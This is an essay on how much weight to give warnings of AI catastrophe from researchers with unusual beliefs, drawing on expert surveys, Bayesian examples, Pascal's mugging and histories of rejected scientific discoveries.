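The research group AI Impacts runs the largest survey of AI researchers, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises its latest round. The group invited people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI research venues, collected their answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean about 18. When AI Impacts asked the same question in 2023, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reproduces the question's wording.

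The survey has serious weaknesses as a test of expert opinion. Only about 10 per cent of the 19,874 people invited replied, and worried researchers may have been keener to answer. Respondents also gave inconsistent answers about timing. They gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. Since the wording of the question shifted their answers by 56 years, their forecasts of extinction are not precise either.

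The survey's third weakness is who ran it. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds since 2016, is a long-standing member of the rationalist community, and MIRI supported AI Impacts in its early years. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she says misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Sceptics don't have to rely on her defence, because the questions are public and anyone could put them to the same researchers.

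Selection can greatly distort such figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard discussion of AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. But even with a low response rate, the survey of researchers sets a minimum for how many are worried. Of the 1,489 who answered one version of the extinction question, 51 per cent, or about 760 published researchers, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. If everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk smaller than that, these researchers would still be about one in 26 of those invited. Even at that share, which is the lowest it could reasonably be, the worry is a minority view among experts and not one confined to a forum.

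Other surveys ask about disasters short of extinction, and their results are easily confused with estimates of extinction risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and one bad hurricane can cause losses that large. The result supports worry about AI in general but is almost no evidence about the risk of extinction.

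In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40 per cent wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Yet almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the main dangers came from how people would use it. The sample is small and a news outlet chose it, but these mixed answers are very different from the near-certainty of Yudkowsky's book.

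### The letter and the paper

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* counted more than 1,250 signatories, including Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The magazine's reporter wrote that they had "begged" the American government to slow AI down. The passage quoted from the letter is milder, saying that society "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to slow the whole industry deliberately.

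Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could sign the letter, so the signatures are poor evidence that extinction is likely and fairly good evidence that many people who build AI don't feel in control of its pace. The signers had little obvious reason to embarrass their employers. It would help to know how many of their colleagues saw the letter and declined to sign.

In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) asked in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. The 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Barto, who won the Turing Award for helping to invent reinforcement learning. LeCun did not take part (HotNews, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*).

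Their argument depends on a number, r, which compares the growth in research labour with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Better AI systems amount to more researchers, who then build better systems. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because the added labour more than makes up for the extra difficulty, and fades if r is below 1. Estimates from past AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months.

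Chan and colleagues say that the data behind these estimates are limited and that the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the process. They place extinction at the far end of a range of possible outcomes. An economist can dispute every step of this argument without knowing what any author thinks about cryonics. Hanson would presumably start by disputing the assumption that nothing else gets in the way.

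Among the benefits that such an explosion might bring sooner, Chan and colleagues list "highly scalable atom-by-atom manufacturing", which is close to the molecular machines that Cegłowski includes among the beliefs he deplores. Some readers will conclude that respectable researchers have taken up the odd ideas along with the fear of AI. Others will conclude that the idea was never as odd as Cegłowski thought. The paper mentions the technology only as a possibility, and its argument does not depend on it.

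### The same community

In Talking Points Memo, Marshall worries that so many of these people know each other. Jacob Coxon is his latest example. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, studied mathematics at Cambridge and joined a circle of rationalists in London before he worked on AI. He says he relates to the rationalists but opposes some practices associated with them, such as polyamory. The profile doesn't mention cryonics.

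Goertzel makes the strongest case against treating Coxon as an alarmed insider. He says Coxon came to OpenAI from the effective altruism world and "was already looking at it through the EA/doomer lens". He also says 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the movement, has long encouraged young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Some of his evidence about money is second-hand, and he calls one figure "online gossip". But if the movement sends worried people into AI companies, their presence there is partly a result of recruitment.

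A researcher's resignation can be much weaker evidence of danger if he already feared AI when he was hired. Suppose such a researcher has a 6 per cent chance of resigning with a public warning if what he sees at work is alarming, and a 3 per cent chance if it isn't. For a researcher who arrived unworried, the chances are 2 per cent and 0.25 per cent. The first researcher's resignation doubles the odds that something alarming is going on, while the second's multiplies them by eight.

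Coxon seems to fall somewhere between the two. He spent about three years on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, and a friend who thought the work was dangerous failed to talk him out of it. A former colleague at OpenAI called him a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. Coxon says AI progressed in mathematics much faster than he had expected. That is consistent with a change of mind, but it is his own account, and his motives are in dispute.

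Several of those who backed Coxon have closer ties. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic used to work at MIRI. He put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, was for years a prominent writer on LessWrong. He calls Coxon "right" in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Their support adds little to Coxon's because witnesses who share a source are not independent. The same caution applies to video interviews in which Palisade Research, a non-profit, collected the fears of twelve current and former laboratory staff. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

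However, a shared background weakens only one of Coxon's two claims much. His opinion that AI could kill everyone may come more from Bostrom than from anything he saw at work. He also reported that people inside the companies "earnestly believe" it. He was in a good position to hear what his colleagues thought, and some of them have since confirmed his report under their own names.

The September paper has ties of this kind too. Chan works at GovAI, which began inside the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, and Hilary Greaves, a co-author, is a philosopher who used to run an Oxford institute that effective altruists helped to fund. A strict critic could exclude everyone with such a connection, but that would still leave Barto, Horvitz and Hinton, who spent his career on neural networks and began to fear AI in his seventies. Hinton and Bengio have certainly read some of the same arguments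 as the rationalists, and they talk to each other, so their views are not wholly independent. But they rejected the argument for years as experts before changing their minds, which is different from first reading it at 19 among friends who already believe it.

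## What it costs to dismiss an unusual claim that is true

A critic who ignores anyone with odd beliefs saves a lot of time, because most strange claims are false. But he will eventually dismiss someone who is right. Whether his policy is sensible depends on how often that happens and how much is lost when it does.

### Clara's thousand letters

Suppose an official, Clara, receives 1,000 letters, each making an outlier claim, meaning one far from what most informed people accept. Ten of the claims are true, but she doesn't know which. An expert can check any one of them in a week and is always right. To save time, Clara throws away every letter from a writer who holds odd beliefs about other things, which removes 80 per cent of the false claims and 50 per cent of the true ones.

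She then has 203 letters left, 5 of them true, so the share of true claims has risen from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent. She has saved 797 checks and lost 5 true claims, which is about 160 checks saved for each true claim lost. Her rule makes sense only if finding a true claim is worth between about 41 and 160 checks. If it is worth less, she should throw all the letters away, because she needs 203 checks to find the 5 true claims that remain, or about 41 each. If it is worth more, she should check all the letters.

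About 0.6 per cent of the letters in her bin are true, compared with 1 per cent of the original pile, so her throwing a letter away is only weak evidence against it.

These percentages are invented. The rule works less well if odd people are usually the first to support any new idea. In the imaginary country, nonconformists made up more than nine-tenths of the early advocates of any new claim, true or false. If Clara threw away all their letters, she would lose nine of the ten true claims. One in 104 of the letters she threw away would contain a true claim, compared with one in 100 of all the letters.

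Still, most people need some filter, because arguments for strange claims reach more people than the rebuttals do. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* describes how the forecaster Sam Atis noticed that many of his friends thought education was useless because they had read Bryan Caplan's book. Hardly anyone had read the dull literature review that found the opposite. People who trust whatever arguments reach them will believe too many strange claims.

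Clara's letters are also simpler than real ones, because each is either true or false. One reader of *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* thought contrarians are usually wrong but often exaggerate something real. For instance, it is wrong to claim that medicine doesn't improve health, but spending more on medicine often doesn't improve it. Someone who dismisses the claim that AI will certainly kill everyone may also dismiss the much more modest claim that the risk deserves research.

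### When the claim is about a catastrophe

A true warning of a catastrophe would be worth far more than 160 checks. Suppose a government could pay $100 million for a thorough investigation of Ruth's warning about AI. If the warning is true, the catastrophe would kill 80 million people, about 1 per cent of humanity, and the investigation would lower the chance of that by one percentage point, saving 800,000 lives on average. If the warning is false, the investigation would save nobody.

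The government could also halt the development of advanced AI. Suppose this would cost $10 trillion and, if the warning is true, cut the chance of the catastrophe from 100 to 50 per cent. The table gives the cost per life saved at each of the three probabilities that Ruth's listener might reach.

| Probability that the warning is true | Investigation | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6%, if he knows of no odd beliefs | $1,200 | $2.4 million |
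| 4.6%, after learning of the cryonics | $2,700 | $5.4 million |
| 2%, if he ignores Ruth completely | $6,300 | $12.5 million |

The more an advocate asks for, the more her reliability matters. American regulators often accept safety rules that cost millions of dollars for each life they save, so the investigation is a bargain in every row. Ruth's belief in cryonics should change what the listener thinks of her claim, but he should want somebody to investigate either way. Her belief can change the decision about the halt, because a government willing to spend up to $4 million to save a life would pay for the halt at 10.6 per cent but not at 4.6 per cent.

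Acting on a false warning can also do harm that investigating it would not. In 1976 American health officials feared a deadly influenza epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and several hundred vaccinated people developed a paralysing illness that investigators linked to the vaccine. The officials were respected experts with ordinary opinions, so dismissing warnings from people with odd beliefs would not have ruled theirs out.

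### Pascal's mugger

This calculation can justify almost anything. If Ruth had said that a billion people would die instead of 80 million, the investigation would look more than twelve times as worthwhile, although she would have given no new evidence. Yudkowsky described the extreme case in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The victim is almost sure the stranger is lying. But if the number is big enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability that the threat is real gives more expected deaths than five dollars could prevent in any other way.

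Bostrom later wrote a version of Pascal's mugging in which the mugger has forgotten his gun. He offers to repay Pascal many times over the next day, and keeps raising the offer until Pascal calculates that he should accept and hands over his wallet. Anyone who predicts doom could use the same trick. William Miller's followers believed that eternity was at stake in 1844, and by this reasoning that should have outweighed any other use of their money.

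A limit on how many claims someone can check removes much of the problem. Suppose that 40 of Clara's letters predict the end of the world and she can check only four. Because the stakes are the same in all 40, she has to pick the claims that are most plausible and easiest to check. Describing a worse apocalypse doesn't make a letter more likely to be checked.

Hanson suggested a second answer, lowering the prior as the claimed stakes rise. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of billions, so anyone who claims to be is probably mistaken, and the bigger the number he names, the less likely he is to be right. The mugger gains nothing by adding a zero if that makes his claim ten times less believable. But Yudkowsky pointed out that a strict version of this rule would stop people from believing a true claim of this kind, such as the one MIRI imagined Borlaug making, however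 good the evidence.

Neither answer is a reason to dismiss a warning whose probability is not tiny. Even the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI is about one in 260, and people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. Yudkowsky himself has said that people should not justify work on AI safety by a tiny chance that it matters, since he thinks the chance is large. An advocate who says that we must act even if the odds are one in a billion is making the mugger's argument, and listeners can ignore that argument without knowing anything about her other beliefs.

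In his interview with Hanson, Hanania argued that many clever people who don't join apocalyptic cults or believe other stories about the end of the world have come to fear AI despite their initial doubts. That is some reason to think this fear more plausible than those other stories. It is a weaker reason because these people are often programmers, who may find a story about software easier to believe than most people do.

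### Wegener, Semmelweis and Marshall

People who defend unusual claims usually mention a few scientists whose colleagues rejected ideas that turned out to be correct. The popular versions of these stories leave out some of the reasons for the rejection.

Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. Many geologists resented a meteorologist intruding on their field, but they also had good objections, which the popular version of the story leaves out. The forces he proposed were far too weak to move a continent, and he thought Greenland was drifting away from Europe hundreds of times faster than it is. Several geologists, including Arthur Holmes in Britain and Alexander du Toit in South Africa, agreed with him. Most of the others accepted plate tectonics in the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor gave them evidence that Wegener, who died in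 1930, never had.

In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths fell from 18 per cent of mothers in April to about 2 per cent in June. Many doctors ignored this, but Semmelweis also made himself hard to believe. He at first blamed particles from corpses, which couldn't explain outbreaks in places where nobody dissected bodies, and he didn't publish a full account until 1861. He then wrote open letters that called his opponents murderers. He died in an asylum in 1865. The popular version, in which the profession was too proud to admit that doctors were killing their patients and drove him mad, leaves out these reasons for doubting him.

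Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two Australian doctors, proposed in the early 1980s that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. The *Lancet* had published their findings by the time Marshall drank the bacteria in 1984, and other laboratories soon found the same bacteria in their own patients. Marshall got gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and not an ulcer as in the popular version, where doctors mock the pair for decades until he drinks the bacteria. An American government panel recommended antibiotics for ulcers in 1994, after researchers had spent much of the decade running trials to find out whether killing the bacteria cured people.

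All three men waited longer than the evidence justified, and in Semmelweis's case women died because of the delay. No one held odd side beliefs against any of them. Wegener did have a second unpopular opinion, that meteorites made the Moon's craters, which was also correct.

Scientists may still dispute an unusual claim after it wins a Nobel Prize. Nautilus' *The Prizefighters* describes how Stanley Prusiner won the prize for showing that a protein alone could cause diseases such as mad cow disease. On the day of the announcement, the head of neuropathology at Yale complained that a virus would turn out to be the cause.

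### Papers that journals turned down

In *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (2009), Campanario collected laureates' own accounts of how colleagues received their prizewinning work. He found 19 laureates whose discoveries other scientists resisted and 24 who had trouble getting manuscripts past editors or referees.

The reasons for rejection vary. Hans Krebs sent *Nature* his paper on the citric acid cycle, the series of reactions by which cells get energy from food. The editor replied that he already had enough letters to fill seven or eight weeks. A biochemical journal rejected Arne Tiselius's paper on a method of separating proteins because it was too "physical". Referees objected when Thomas Cech used the word "catalysis" for something RNA does, because they thought only proteins could catalyze reactions. When Baruch Blumberg's team linked a newly found antigen to hepatitis,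 the referees said there were already many candidate viruses. They were using a filter much like Clara's, since most earlier candidates had been wrong.

Some of the rejections were justified. A referee found mistakes in Robert Laughlin's first theory of the effect he later won a prize for explaining. Frank Macfarlane Burnet's early paper on antibodies lacked evidence, and he then collected more. Campanario warns that his sample is not systematic, so it can't show how often good work meets resistance. It leaves out anyone whose important discovery was never accepted after being rejected, and the many authors whose work deserved to be turned down.

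Tracking every paper submitted to a journal gives better evidence. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. Papers with better reviews generally received more citations, and Siler and colleagues concluded that the editors mostly chose well. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers in the sample, 12 of them without peer review.

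Newspapers and scientific magazines took this to mean that journals turn away outstanding work. A statistician's blog post, *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, points out that journals accepting only 6.2 per cent of papers would reject all of any 14 papers by chance about 40 per cent of the time. So the result doesn't show that journals are biased against the best papers, though it does suggest that they are not very good at spotting them. Journals three times as likely to accept one of these papers as an ordinary one would have rejected all 14 only about 6 per cent of the time.

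A broader study, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, found that papers that ended up among a journal's most cited tenth were 23 per cent as likely as the others to have been rejected earlier by an editor alone. They were 41 per cent as likely to have been rejected after review. Clara rejects true claims 62.5 per cent as often as false ones, so these editors do much better than she does. They have an advantage because they read the paper, while she looks only at who wrote it. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because authors cite some papers for a useful method or to disagree with them.

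There is some evidence of bias against novelty itself. Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned grant proposals to expert reviewers and found that the reviewers gave lower scores to very novel ones. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, found that papers drawing on unusual combinations of earlier work were more likely to become highly cited in the long run, but took longer to do so and appeared in less prestigious journals.

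### One gate or many

Rejection did less harm in most of these cases than one might expect, because the authors could submit elsewhere. Krebs published in another journal within two months. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Mapping the Flow of Rejected Manuscripts* (2012) summarises a survey of 923 biology journals. About three-quarters of the papers appeared in the first journal their authors tried, and those first rejected by another journal received more citations on average than the rest. Perhaps the authors improved them after reading the reviews.

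Suppose three journals each reject half of all true claims. If their mistakes are independent, one true claim in eight will be rejected by all three, but if they all reject the same claims, half will. A person's reputation for odd beliefs can affect her submissions to every journal, so it is more likely to make all of them reject the same claim than one editor's taste or a lack of space is.

No editor or referee mentions the author's other beliefs in any of the journal rejections that Campanario describes. *Nature* and *Science* both turned down an early paper on copying DNA by Kary Mullis, whose opinions about HIV later became notorious, but the editors of *Science* apparently did so because they thought it belonged in a lesser journal.

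The closest famous case is probably Johannes Kepler's theory that the Moon's attraction causes the tides, which is essentially right. Galileo wrote that he was astonished that such an intelligent man believed in the Moon's power over the waters, which he dismissed as occult. The idea sounded like astrology, and Kepler did cast horoscopes. But Galileo objected to the idea's association with the occult and did not say that casting horoscopes made Kepler a poor judge of tides. He was also defending his own theory that the Earth's motion makes the seas slosh.

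These histories are weak evidence of how much harm the critics' filter does. They show that experts who examine an unusual claim sometimes reject a true one. Nobody has counted how often listeners refused to examine a true claim because they found another of the speaker's beliefs absurd. Such cases would be hard to find because listeners who never examined a claim may have left no record of it.

### Weirdness points

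People who hold unusual opinions know that others will think less of them for it, and some adjust what they say. Peter Wildeford, an effective altruist, gave them well-known advice in *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”* (2014). He compared an advocate's freedom to be strange to a limited supply of money. He argued that someone who urges friends to become vegan, open the borders, sign up for cryonics and give half their income to MIRI will probably persuade them of nothing, and will do better by dressing conventionally and arguing for only one of these. LessWrong's *Weirdness Points* makes the stronger claim that a person with dozens of unconventional beliefs and habits will seem too eccentric to be worth attention.

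The psychologist Edwin Hollander, in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958), defined a person's credit as how far he can depart from a group's expectations before the group punishes him. He gains credit by being good at what the group does, or through qualities such as friendliness or standing elsewhere, and loses it by behaving oddly. When it reaches zero, the group no longer counts him as a member. A person has a separate balance in each group, and the same odd behaviour uses up less credit for a member of high standing than for one of low standing.

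This last point agrees with Bayes' rule. Ruth's belief in cryonics lowered the listener's trust in her much less if he began at 90 per cent than if he began at 50. People had good reason to keep listening to Hinton after he said that AI systems have subjective experiences, because they had so much other evidence of his ability. But Hollander's credits also include charm and social position, which are weak evidence that someone is right.

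Wildeford doubted his own evidence, and his readers raised other objections. One said that people who share an unusual belief tend to listen to each other more, so a vegan may find it easier to interest another vegan in effective altruism. Another warned that people who change their opinions to be more persuasive may lose track of what is true. A third, who had always felt odd, said the idea made her feel that each strange thing she did was harming the world. Wildeford answered that he had meant the advice for people trying to persuade others, and that they can earn points as well as spend them.

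Wildeford's post also suggested that effective altruists should perhaps leave AI to MIRI and say little about it at 80,000 Hours. Anyone who followed this advice would have kept quiet about a danger that Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers later warned about. In 2022 Wildeford wrote that people had taken the post more seriously than he intended, that he wasn't sure it had done more good than harm, and that strangeness had brought attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk.

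### Telling audiences what they expect

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models how reputational pressure affects what news firms report. Consumers who don't know how good a news source is reasonably think better of it when its reports agree with what they already believe. Firms want a reputation for quality, so they slant their reports towards their customers' opinions, which can leave everybody worse off, including the firms.

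Suppose an audience is 90 per cent sure a new technology is safe. Half of experts are good and always right, and the other half are poor and right 60 per cent of the time. If an expert says the technology is safe, the audience's confidence that she is a good expert rises from 50 to 61 per cent. If she says it is dangerous, that confidence falls to 19 per cent. A poor expert who has found signs of danger therefore has a reason to hide them.

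If the poor experts all said "safe" every time, reassurance would be less informative. Hearing one expert say "safe" lowers the chance of danger from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent when everyone is honest, but only to 5.3 per cent when the poor experts always say it. In practice some poor experts would still give warnings, because if none did, an audience that understood this would know that any warning came from a good expert.

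Concern for reputation can distort both sides of the AI debate. In 2005 an expert who warned of an AI catastrophe risked her reputation with almost any audience. Now that many people are frightened, an expert on a popular podcast may gain by sounding frightened too. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less slant when consumers get independent evidence, so published experiments and incident reports should make experts on both sides more honest.

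*Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity* (Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz, 2020) shows theoretically that the threat of punishment encourages people to conform, while the prospect of reward encourages them to differ. A rationalist may therefore hide her unusual views on television and exaggerate them on a forum whose members admire bold ideas.

### When people hide what they believe

If listeners punish a belief in cryonics, fewer people will admit to it. In the worked example, 20 per cent of unreliable thinkers and 5 per cent of reliable ones held this belief. Suppose four-fifths of the believers in each group now keep quiet. Unreliable thinkers are still four times as likely as reliable ones to admit the belief, so hearing it should lower trust as much as before. But only 4 per cent of unreliable thinkers now admit it, instead of 20, and the listener learns almost nothing from somebody's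 silence.

Reliable and unreliable believers may not hide an unusual belief equally often. Suppose 20 per cent of unreliable thinkers and 5 per cent of reliable ones hold it, and a listener starts out thinking a person is equally likely to be either. If unscrupulous people are quicker to hide things, nine-tenths of the unreliable believers might keep quiet, but only half of the reliable ones. Then 2 per cent of unreliable thinkers and 2.5 per cent of reliable ones admit to the belief, so admitting it is slight evidence of reliability. But careful people may be quicker to see how admitting it could harm them. If the proportions are reversed, someone who admits it has only about a 5 per cent chance of being reliable. A listener who doesn't know who is hiding the belief can't tell which case applies.

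Reluctance to admit unusual beliefs already affects the evidence about AI's leading critics and advocates. Hanson, More and Yudkowsky have all discussed cryonics openly for decades, but a researcher who signed up quietly would be listed as having ordinary opinions. The anonymous LessWrong surveys are less prone to this problem because nobody can hold an answer against the respondent.

People are sometimes penalized for being candid about unusual beliefs. Friends of Alfred Russel Wallace tried around 1880 to get him a government pension. The botanist Joseph Hooker at first refused to help, partly because Wallace had damaged his standing by promoting spiritualism. Hooker later gave way, and Wallace got the pension in 1881. A younger naturalist with the same beliefs might have decided it was safer to keep them private.

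### Better ways to use the suspicion

Clara could use her suspicion to decide which letters to check first, rather than which to throw away, and go back to the rest when she has time. She could also spend two hours on each letter before deciding whether an expert should spend a week on it. Suppose this quick look eliminates 80 per cent of the false claims but only 20 per cent of the true ones. Each quick look takes a twentieth as long as a full check, so 1,000 of them take as long as 50 full checks.

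| What Clara does | Cost in full checks | True claims found |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every letter | 1,000 | 10 |
| Throws away letters from people with odd beliefs | 203 | 5 |
| Checks the other letters first, then takes some from the bin | 256 | 5.3 |
| Takes a quick look at every letter, then checks the rest | 256 | 8 |

The quick look does best because Clara reads the claim instead of judging the writer. Its success rate is invented, but rejecting true claims a quarter as often as false ones is close to what journal editors achieved in the study of cited papers. Quick looks aren't always this accurate. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* acknowledges that editors need to sort papers quickly because reviewers have little time, but it also reports that editors of the same journal agreed only modestly when they sorted the same papers, because they were judging vague qualities such as novelty.

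Most people can't tell in two hours whether an argument about machine learning is sound. They can still find out whether the speaker makes a definite claim, whether she says what would change her mind, and whether people able to judge the argument have replied to it. For example, anyone who has read Cegłowski's talk can also read MIRI's long reply.

When a quick judgment is wrong, it helps if people can reverse it. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health for money to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The reviewers refused because they thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence in the genome. He went ahead anyway and applied again in 1984 with results. According to Campanario, the same panel began its reply by saying it was glad he had not followed its advice.

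People are also less likely to hide unusual beliefs if listeners respond by trusting them somewhat less rather than by refusing to listen. Ruth may admit that she believes in cryonics if she expects to lose only a little trust, but she has good reason to avoid the question if she expects to be ignored. How much less a listener trusts her should also depend on the decision. The listener can want her warning investigated without supporting a halt to AI development on her word alone.

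Outside reviewers can check a claim for people who lack the time or knowledge to do it themselves. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, wrote a long report arguing that power-seeking AI systems could cause a catastrophe. The foundation asked people with different opinions to review it, including MIRI's Nate Soares and David Thorstad, a philosopher who has criticised effective altruism's focus on the far future. They went through his premises one by one and gave their own probabilities. Their estimates of a catastrophe by 2070 ranged from far below 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent.

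Reviews like these show exactly which step each reader rejects, although the foundation had some influence over the result through its choice of reviewers. They are less useful than they could be because, as Hanson says in the interview, people with an unusual theory care more about a short dismissal from somebody famous than about a careful reply from somebody obscure. The famous person plainly hasn't studied the details, so the dismissal convinces the theory's believers that they are right and that the world is ignoring them. Critics who refuse to engage with people who believe in cryonics encourage them in the same way, and advocates who answer only their most famous critics miss the objections that would test them best.
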